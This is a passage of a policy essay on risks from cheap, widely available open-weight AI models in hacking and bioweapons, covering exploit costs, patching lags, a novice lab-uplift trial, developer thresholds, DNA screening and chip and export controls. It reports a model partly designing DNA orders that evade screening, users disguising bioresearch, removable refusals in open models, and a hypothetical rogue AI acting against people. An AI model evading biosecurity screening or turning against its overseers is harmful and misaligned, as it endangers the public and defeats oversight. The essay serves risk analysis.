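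The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence of how much danger there was in April. Irregular's results and Epoch AI's longer estimate of the lag both suggest that GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos Preview. Attackers also got it only after Glasswing's members had spent months fixing flaws, so they faced better-defended software than they would have in April. We would expect a quiet September whether Glasswing worked or the danger had been exaggerated from the start. A month is also a very short time to judge by. Criminals took years to make much use of machine-written text because they waited for convenient tools, and companies often discover a break-in long after it happens.

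Lambert makes a stronger point about the other steps in an attack. The Firefox exploit works only on people who visit the attacker's page, so the attacker still has to attract or redirect them there. The attacker also has to use the stolen data and avoid being caught. Criminals already had plenty of unpatched machines to attack before AI arrived. If a shortage of exploits wasn't limiting them, cheaper exploits may not change much.

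The security blogger Joshua Saxe disagrees in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe grants that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but argues that an AI agent running on a criminal's own computer can help with many tasks at once, from breaking in to moving around the victim's network. The hacker with 14 victims is a small example, since he lacked skill at nearly every stage and AI supplied much of it at each one.

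Lambert revisited his argument on 30 October, after the wave of disclosures. He largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for that. He thought the word would still suit readers who already expected AI to bring a difficult period but would mislead others. He saw a big difference between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

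Lambert's view would gain support if, a year after GLM-5.3's release, attackers were clearly using open models of its level but ransom payments, insurance claims and hours of lost service had stayed near their earlier trends. The warnings would gain support if hospitals, power or payment systems failed for long periods and investigators traced the failures to AI-built exploits, especially if the attackers could not have built those exploits without AI. The number of disclosed flaws supports neither side, because both expected it to rise and much of the rise comes from defenders looking harder.

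None of this would directly test the claim about April, because nobody can rerun the spring without Glasswing. A rough check is to take the flaws in April's software that defenders later fixed and count how many a model like Mythos Preview could have exploited. Xiao and colleagues' results are a start. Mythos Preview built exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox flaws and 8 of 21 Windows flaws, though it had the published fixes to guide it. If the weights had been public, anyone could have tried this on every other popular program at the same time. By autumn, only the slowest owners were still exposed to many of these flaws.

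The first two months of GLM-5.3 don't seem to have been a "disaster", but the calm that Lambert relied on came after months of repairs, so "fine" seems to understate the danger in April.

### What defenders cannot easily change

Browsers are the best case for defenders, since their makers can send a fix to hundreds of millions of people within days. Xiao and colleagues write that attacks on already published flaws have done most of their harm to systems that are slow or difficult to patch. Industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power systems, often stop for maintenance only at fixed times. Many medical devices run software that only the manufacturer can update.

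In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, mostly through Windows computers that lacked a two-month-old fix. It also affected versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported, and the company made an exception and published a fix for Windows XP, which was then 15 years old.

A flaw in abandoned software is worse because nobody is left to write a fix, so every exploit for it keeps working for as long as the machine stays in use. Attacking every weekly version of Firefox at $1,000 each would cost $52,000 a year. A $2,000 exploit, like those for Windows, would cost $200 a year if it worked for ten years on a device that nobody updates.

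Owners can protect a machine they cannot patch by disconnecting it or restricting network access to it, but only if they know it is there. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, a security specialist named Gallagher argues that cheap offensive AI will hit connected devices such as old security cameras, door controls and building heating systems hardest, because their owners often don't know what they have and rarely patch it. He says office computers get far more monitoring.

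AI models are also getting better at attacking industrial systems. In its first tests of Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute found that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial site, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. Epoch AI notes that the stronger version Anthropic gave to Glasswing's members later finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, when no other model had finished it. GLM-5.3 is probably not that good yet. If open models stay a few months behind, one will match that result long before most factories replace their equipment.

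### Scoring hacking

The scoring table needs two columns for hacking, one for maintained software and one for systems that rarely change, because attackers can choose between them. More secure browsers may push some attackers towards old hospital equipment, so improving maintained software reduces total harm less than one might expect.

| Does this hold harm down? | Well-maintained software | Systems that rarely or never get updates |
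|---|---|---|
| A target that moves | Yes: fixes arrive weekly, though attackers can study them first | No: an old exploit keeps working |
| Limiting inputs | Weakly: AI supplies much of the skill, but attackers still need access and a way to profit | Weakly: the same, though some machines are not connected to the internet |
| Defence cheaper than attack | Partly: one fix protects every user, but attacking a new Firefox version cost about $1,000 | No: replacing equipment costs far more than reusing an exploit |
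| Fast adaptation | Partly: days or weeks, while building an exploit can take hours | No: years, or never |
| Hard to copy, or easy to recall | No: anyone can keep a copy of GLM-5.3 | No: the same |
| Attribution and deterrence | Weakly: careless hackers get caught, and careful ones often do not | Weakly: the same |
| A low ceiling on one actor's harm | Partly: most losses are money and data, but shared software exposes millions of people at once | No: a failure at a hospital or power company can kill people |

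## Biological weapons: a target that is slow to change

A browser company can send all its users a fix for a flaw within days, but nobody can do that for the human body. A germ that killed healthy people in 1945 can generally kill them today, unless doctors have found a vaccine or a treatment. An AI model that can help somebody turn such a germ into a weapon will be about as useful for that purpose in ten years, however good the newest models are by then. This makes biological weapons the AI case that most resembles the fission bomb.

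Contagious biological weapons are worse than fission bombs in one way, because the disease spreads by itself and the damage doesn't depend on how much of it the attacker made. A bomb destroys one area once, and its maker needs more uranium or plutonium for the next one. Covid-19, whatever its origin, gives an idea of the scale. Countries have reported more than 7 million deaths from it, and the World Health Organization estimates the true toll for 2020 and 2021 alone at about 15 million. Many biological weapons are not contagious, though, and harm only the people they reach directly.

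In another way, biological weapons are less bad than bombs, because people can become immune to a disease. A vaccine works rather like a software patch, except that scientists have to develop one for each disease, factories have to make billions of doses, and each person has to agree to take it.

### How long a defence takes

Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine eleven months later. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast. In those eleven months countries reported about 1.5 million deaths from the disease.

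The G7 governments have since backed a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Even that would be slow. If cases double every week, they grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days, so 50 cases become a million. (In practice people start avoiding each other long before then, which slows the spread at great cost.)

Good masks, cleaner indoor air and stockpiles of protective equipment work against almost any airborne disease, so governments could put them in place before knowing which disease is coming. But equipping a whole country takes years. For now, safety from biological attack depends mostly on how few people try it and how few of those could succeed.

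### What an attacker still needs

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that also sought nuclear weapons, had plenty of money and several trained scientists. It tried repeatedly to spread disease in the early 1990s but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody that way. Its nerve gas attacks did kill people, including 13 on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from practice rather than reading, and the cult seems to have had too little of it.

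Skill is a much weaker barrier than fissile material. Universities teach it to many students every year, and people keep it once they learn it. AI can also supply part of it, since much of what beginners lack is advice.

Biological materials are harder to restrict than plutonium. Plutonium has few civilian uses outside the nuclear industry, whereas hospitals and research laboratories routinely stock most of what a biological attacker would need. Governments license and inspect the laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs, but they can't restrict everything else without stopping medical research. Anyone with a small amount of a germ can also grow more, which is not true of plutonium.

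Companies that make DNA to order are the closest equivalent to nuclear inspectors. Researchers usually order long pieces of DNA from these firms instead of making them themselves. Many of the firms compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and query or refuse suspicious requests. This screening applies even if the customer used an AI model with no safeguards, but it only protects against orders that firms actually screen. The main industry group's 2009 screening rules were voluntary, and the American and British governments began with guidance rather than laws.

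Screening, unlike the human body, is something defenders can improve quickly. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported a weakness in the screening software after working with the software's suppliers on a fix.

There is only limited evidence on how well screening stands up to recent models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a test of whether the model can design DNA orders that would escape screening and still work. The model met every criterion for one of ten targets. Anthropic concluded that its models can get past some screening checks but don't do so reliably. It plans to drop the test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work in a laboratory.

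### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI removes the skill barrier comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

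Of these participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, but nobody taught them laboratory methods. They received a list of goals and an inventory of supplies, some of which were irrelevant, and had to work out the rest. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

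The five tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The middle three were the core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing the virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

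AI made no statistically significant difference on the main measure. The difference in growing cells just missed significance in the full group but was significant among people who attended regularly, who were probably also more motivated. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI hurts) to 2.62. Their estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3, whereas multiplying a gain of 1.4 across three stages would give nearly 3. This may be because the same capable people tended to succeed at everything.

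Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had nearly a two-in-three chance of missing it. Detecting an effect of that size reliably would take about 300 to 400 people in each group. The pooled estimate is more informative than the headline comparison, and it makes it unlikely that the models of 2025 tripled a novice's chances at an average task.

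Like the Livermore physicists, who designed a bomb on the assumption that their country already had plutonium, these novices skipped a hard part, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials. The organisers also simplified some of the tasks and never required participants to join them into one project. But a real group could take years instead of 156 hours.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

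How much we can infer from the trial about later models depends on why AI helped so little. If the novices failed because they lacked hands-on practice, better text would not help them much. Some of the data fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

But growing cells, a hands-on task that people usually learn from a mentor, was easier than the researchers expected, and more than half of the internet group managed it. The novices did much worse than expected at assembling DNA and producing the virus. Much of the difficulty in assembling DNA was choosing the right pieces and supplies, and the models often gave wrong answers about these. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

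In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so missing tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. In one comparison, a 2026 model recommended the correct pieces of DNA and the correct method, while the older one got both wrong.

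This suggests that the trial's result is going out of date, because better models give wrong advice less often. A novice with a 2026 model might still fail, since somebody has to carry out the advice by hand. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, partly because people will get better at using AI and partly because developers will build easier-to-use tools on top of it.

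Developers are already working on such tools. According to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, general AI agents that operate specialised biology software may have abilities that tests of the agent or the software alone would miss. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine laboratory problems in which agents must interpret raw results. Failed experiments and ambiguous images are common in laboratory work, and beginners need more help with them than with textbook facts. A new trial with 2026 models and several times as many people would be more informative than any of this, but it would take months to organise and run, and newer models would probably be out before it finished.

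### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies cannot wait for large trials before each release, so they set thresholds and judge each model against them. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and then use it. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whose help a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon and complete the project.

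CB-1 matters more for cheap older AI. The capability needed to help with a known weapon is fixed, so every later model that reaches it can provide the same help at a lower price. CB-2 matters for how much damage a single attack could do, because nobody would have a vaccine ready for a new disease.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 classification is partly a precaution. When discussing Mythos 5.1, a slightly earlier model, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold, and that it assumed the model did to be safe. In November the company judged that its stronger model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either.

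The public version of that model, Fable 5.2, has biology safeguards, but biomedical research organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The safeguards also hinder honest biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work that could serve either medicine or weapons, such as virology.

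The models already do much better than most people on written tests. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology questions with images, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. Specialists who tried to plan attacks using a version of it that lacked the usual safety training were less impressed. The biologists gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time, and no expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models the top score. The specialists reported that the model gave optimistic plans, which it revised as soon as someone challenged them, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who didn't know the subject carried forward errors that knowledgeable users caught, which is reassuring about novices but less so about trained people.

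A safer exercise gives some idea of how much AI helps trained people. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them plant specialists, each worked with an AI specialist and an AI model. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

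Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from a similar exercise with the newer model. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model has not reached CB-2, but wants Anthropic to specify what result would have reached that threshold. He is also not convinced that this kind of testing would catch a sudden jump in advance.

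The margin has been thin at times. In June, the CB-2 judgment for Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and the company thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-funded attackers. In an outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that most of the judgment depends on human exercises in which the model showed poor strategy, ideas and calibration. Small expert panels produce slow and noisy results, while the models they assess change every few months.

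### Biology in open models

Claude's safeguards don't affect models that people run on their own computers. CAISI put a set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from June 2026. It answered fewer than other Chinese models did but many more than the American ones, and in more detail. The test is private and measures only whether a model answers and in how much detail, so we can't tell from it whether the answers were right. It also gives only a lower limit on misuse, since someone who hosts the model can remove its refusals.

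Direct measurements of dangerous biological knowledge in open models are scarcer. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one of them to be as capable as possible at tasks that require such knowledge. It still did worse than the company's closed model o3, and added only slightly to what other open models could do. Much stronger open models have appeared since.

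General ability gives a rough idea of how capable open models are in biology. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025 and is newer than any model in the novice trial. Anthropic first switched on its stricter biology safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, one of the models the novices used. If biology has kept pace with other abilities, anyone can now download a model at or above the level that first prompted those safeguards. That is less alarming in light of the trial, where models of that level, with their filters off, helped novices only modestly. The next open models are a greater concern. Open models have trailed by roughly four to eight months in hacking, and a similar lag in biology would make something like Mythos 5 available to download by early 2027.

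### Would a small attack come first?

Scott Alexander makes a more hopeful argument in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that most bioterrorists are incompetent. Among the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list, the median death toll is zero, and the list omits people the police caught beforehand. Most traditional agents don't scale up to mass killing either. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. Doubling their effectiveness might mean that a campaign kills two people instead of one. Alexander expects governments to panic and act at that point, since people hate preparing for disasters but readily react to them. He therefore sees no need to spend political effort on restricting open models in advance.

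History gives this some support. In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing a biological agent to American politicians and journalists, killing five people, and Congress later set aside $5.6 billion for medicines against biological and other unconventional attacks. Covid-19 is a less encouraging precedent. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had arrived fastest during the pandemic.

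Alexander concedes what he considers the strongest counterargument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the twofold stage and the thousandfold one. The strength of this objection depends on how long that interval lasts and how often small attacks that people recognise as AI-assisted occur. Going from 2 to 1,000 takes about nine doublings, so if AI's effect doubles every four months, the interval lasts about three years. If the attacks arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). The rates below are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

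| Recognised small attacks | None in 1 year | None in 3 years | None in 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 82% | 55% | 30% |
| One every two years | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| Two a year | 14% | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, which would move the world down the table. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse that the company had stopped, contains a hint of this. McPhillips, who covered it for CNN, writes that it describes five cases in which users tried to hide the purpose of their biological research, and that the company counted about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days. That count could include a good deal of honest science, but it is still a kind of early warning, and one that did not depend on anyone dying. However, the company got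 it by monitoring its own service, and nobody can monitor a downloaded model in the same way.

A small attack gives no warning if people don't recognise it as an attack. In 1993 people living near an Aum Shinrikyo building in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. It came from a failed biological attack, but the authorities learned this only after arresting the cult's members two years later. An attacker who used an open model at home might leave no sign of having done so unless the police seized the computer.

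Deaths per attack may also not rise gradually from two to a thousand. Alexander's example assumes that AI increases the number of deaths per attack, but AI could instead raise the chance that an attack works at all, as it may have slightly raised the novices' chance of completing laboratory tasks. If AI raises a project's chance of spreading a contagious disease from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the first success would be no less deadly than it would have been without AI.

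Contagion makes the jump sharper, because a small increase in *R*, the average number of people each patient infects, can turn a cluster that a local hospital could deal with into an epidemic. When *R* is below 1, a single case leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) cases, including itself, which is 2 cases at *R* = 0.5 and 10 at *R* = 0.9. At *R* = 1.1, the outbreak may not stop until people become immune or change how they live.

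Alexander also expects hacking to alarm governments before biology does. Hacking has their attention, but improving software does nothing about vaccines, and restricting models after the first attack can't recall the copies people already have. A small warning seems likely before a large attack with a non-contagious agent, because the harm grows with the attacker's effort. The argument for such a warning is much weaker for a contagious agent, the kind that could kill millions.

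### Scoring biology

The rating for limiting inputs matters most because those inputs are currently the main constraint on harm. The evidence for that rating is also going out of date fastest.

| Does this hold harm down? | Biological weapons | How good is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| A target that moves | Slowly: a vaccine usually protects against one disease | Good: long experience with vaccines |
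| Limiting inputs | Partly: skill and DNA screening still stop many people, materials stop few | Mixed: one small trial with 2025 models, few public tests of screening |
| Defence cheaper than attack | Probably not: one group could force whole countries to pay | Weak: nobody has good figures for an attacker's costs |
| Fast adaptation | No: months at best for vaccines, years for buildings | Good: eleven months was a record |
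| Hard to copy, or easy to recall | No: anyone can keep a model's weights, and a contagious disease copies itself | Good |
| Attribution and deterrence | Mostly for states, whose own people a contagious disease could reach; weakly for terrorists | Weak: very few cases |
| A low ceiling on one actor's harm | No for contagious diseases, mostly yes for the rest | Fair: natural pandemics give the scale, but no terrorist attack has come near it |

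## Delay, newer AI and preparation as answers to cheap older AI

Hacking and biological weapons call for different defences, so one policy is unlikely to suit both. Most proposals for dealing with cheap AI involve defending against old models with newer ones, keeping dangerous models scarce, or preparing before they spread. People who favour newer AI assume that an old ability becomes less dangerous as everyone else improves, just as old supercomputers lost military value. People who favour scarcity assume that AI has an equivalent of plutonium, which governments can count and guard. Preparation makes sense if defenders can harden the target in time, as DES users could have done by switching ciphers early.

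### Newer models against older ones

The same progress that gives criminals last year's AI capabilities also gives the leading companies better ones, which is the performance effect. Toner's examples are a GPT-6-level defence against GPT-5-level hacking, and vaccines developed with Claude 5 against viruses engineered with Claude 4. Toner expects defence with newer AI to work only in some cases, and it depends on several conditions.

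Defenders need access to the newer model. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a think tank briefing from spring 2026, describes who was likely to miss out when Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the $100 million in free use went to large technology firms, and Anthropic donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. The model cost about five times as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6, so few independent researchers would spend thousands of dollars finding a flaw to report to a volunteer project that pays little or nothing. The programme also appeared to leave out the main makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell.

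Defenders also have to act before the older ability spreads. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed security fixes at least monthly. In most sectors, organisations installed them quarterly or less often. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking, an operator who patches every three months gets one or two rounds of fixes before anyone can download a model with the same hacking ability.

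AI must also be able to help harden the target. Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of the following months, so a better AI designer would have saved very little time. AI might speed up those later steps or spot outbreaks sooner, but it can't do much about people who refuse a vaccine.

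Alexander applies similar reasoning to a rogue AI, meaning one that acts against people's interests without anyone directing it. On Astral Codex Ten he argues that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones for several years and will probably continue to. If the closed models reliably did what people wanted, they would have about six months to warn everyone and prepare before an equally capable open model went rogue, and they would still be ahead after that.

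The six-month figure fits the measured lags reasonably well. It is less certain whether the closed models will be trustworthy, and Alexander says nobody currently knows how to ensure this. He also takes comfort in the idea that people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it. That is only partly true, because Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.2 in two months without changing its base model, and another well-funded group could have started from the same public weights.

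A lead in AI is most useful in a contest, such as when one AI tries to break into a network that another is guarding. It is much less useful once a rogue AI, or a person using AI, has released a contagious disease. If an AI ability turns out to resemble a fission bomb, a government that relied on having better AI would be in the position of the United States facing North Korea. The American arsenal has always been far more advanced, but this has not made Seoul any harder to destroy.

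### Treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for keeping dangerous AI scarce. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Most of the paper is about rivalry between great powers, but one chapter, on keeping AI from terrorists and small hostile states, covers chips, weights and safeguards.

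They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were where the buyer said, and officials would witness the disposal of worn-out chips. The chips could also help with enforcement. A chip can work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known landmarks, and it could shut down if somebody had smuggled it into the wrong country. It could also stop working unless it regularly received a new digital signature from the supplier.

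Hendrycks and colleagues want to secure model weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but not against a superpower's intelligence services, because that would take years and drive out foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. They also want countries to agree never to publish the weights of a model that matches an expert virologist's abilities. Governments would test developers' safeguards, which would include refusals, filters and identity checks that let real virologists still get help. Developers would be presumed partly liable if somebody used their model to cause serious harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to licensing because good practice changes every year.

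The case for controlling chips rests partly on a correlation of more than 95% between the computing used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This supports limiting who can build the best model, but it doesn't show how much computing last year's score will require next year. The table assumes that an ability first takes 100,000 chips to train and that its price then falls fourfold a year. It counts chips of equal price, and the last column is a rough guess.

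| Years later | Chips needed | Who inspectors would have to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | A few companies and governments |
| 2 | 6,250 | Many cloud companies and AI developers |
| 4 | about 390 | Universities and medium-sized firms |
| 6 | about 24 | Small firms and groups of hobbyists |
| 7 | about 6 | Anyone with a well-equipped basement |

Past rates may not last, and a follower needs skilled people as well as chips. Still, Toner's main objection to the plan is that keeping a fixed ability scarce would require inspectors to watch more people every year, with less chance of catching the one who mattered. Publishing a model's weights makes the task harder immediately, since GLM-5.3 already fits on eight server chips.

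Toner does not oppose controlling chips or protecting weights, and thinks chips that report on themselves might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China. Toner objects to presenting these measures as a permanent way to stop terrorists. When pressed, many people who call for AI non-proliferation want something more modest, such as delaying open releases by a year or two, and are at least as worried about AI escaping human control. Toner's own position is similar.

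### When a restriction hits the defenders

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's stated reason was a possible way around the models' hacking safeguards. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls the order the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips.

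Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, so attackers could download a new model while defenders who relied on Anthropic's two models had lost access to them. Both Anthropic models were back in use by August, but it is still unclear whether the order had a sound legal basis. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog asks whether a company exports anything when someone abroad types a question and receives an answer.

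If an AI ability becomes less dangerous with age, as old supercomputers did, governments that restrict it would anger allies and deprive honest users of something that was becoming less dangerous anyway. If it stays dangerous, as fission bombs have, restriction makes more sense because the number of people who have the ability would matter most. But restriction would work only if AI stayed scarce, as plutonium has. Kapoor and Narayanan call non-proliferation brittle for this reason. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they warn that one breakthrough that made training much cheaper could undo it, and that the damage would be greater if a country had prepared nothing else.

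They also ask people who favour unusual government powers to say what limits they would set. They consider a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm has happened, restricts companies rather than the people who cause harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order seems to do all three. Governments have sometimes gone too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

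### What two weeks could achieve

Z.ai waited about two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, which is a very small restriction. According to Baptista and Chen, the company gave selected partners early access and said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The delay was only about three days longer than its rival Moonshot's earlier delay with Kimi K3, for which Moonshot apparently didn't give safety as a reason. Moonshot announced that model on 16 July 2026 and released its weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

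The benefit depends on how quickly people install fixes. If companies close half of their remaining flaws every 159 days, as Empirical Security measured, they close about 6% in two weeks, compared with about 27% if they close half every month. Browser makers did better, since Firefox and Chrome could each ship two weekly updates in that time. The screening and monitoring don't hinder anyone who runs their own copy of the model.

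A two-week delay is too short to change much outside well-maintained software, but it may be more valuable as a precedent. A developer that has once held back weights for safety may find it easier to do so for longer.

### The dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 performed close to the American frontier at a much lower price, which started a political fight in July. The Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, suspected the two companies would benefit from rules that held back their competitors.

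On 24 July a large group of companies published a letter against "premature restrictions", which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces. The signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, Meta, Mozilla and security firms such as CrowdStrike. OpenAI also signed it, two days after the report of its warnings.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can study and adapt to their own systems. Many teams can then look for the same flaws. They add that closed models are also risky, since attackers can breach them, they can fail in ways outsiders do not see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Hugging Face is a good example of their argument, having used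 GLM-5.2 after American models refused to help it investigate a break-in.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted much of the letter but disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, according to Capital Brief. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that he thought a US ban on using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, computing or services that people use to run open ones.

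In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, equal access to AI tools helps defenders only if they can find more than half of the flaws in their systems. That may be true of Chrome but is unlikely for a small hospital's network. The October browser tests fit this, since attacks succeeded against Firefox but not Chrome. The case for open weights as a defensive tool is much weaker in biology, because a vaccine developed with the help of an open model still has to go through trials.

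### Where the law stands

The United States has no general ban on publishing or downloading open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule covering the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its Entity List of restricted foreign companies over distillation. It describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases and support for American open models.

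A White House executive order from June also lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. The framework that officials showed to companies on 4 August is voluntary and exempts open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reports that officials might review open models later if their abilities jump. It is odd to test models that developers could still withdraw but exempt open models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

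Chip controls continue to tighten. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. The rule may make it harder for foreign companies to train or rent out large models, but it will hardly affect someone who needs only eight chips.

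The European Union's AI Act does not ban open weights either. It exempts openly released models from some paperwork, but developers of the most capable ones must still assess and reduce serious risks. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 comparison of the rules in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness, with a rigorous risk assessment determining how open each release could be.

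An American licensing law would face another obstacle, because it is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system, however the courts rule. Even a lawful American ban would not reach the most important developers. Chinese companies have published the strongest open models since 2025, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping urged other countries to seize the opportunity of open-source AI, according to the Atlantic Council.

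### Using the time

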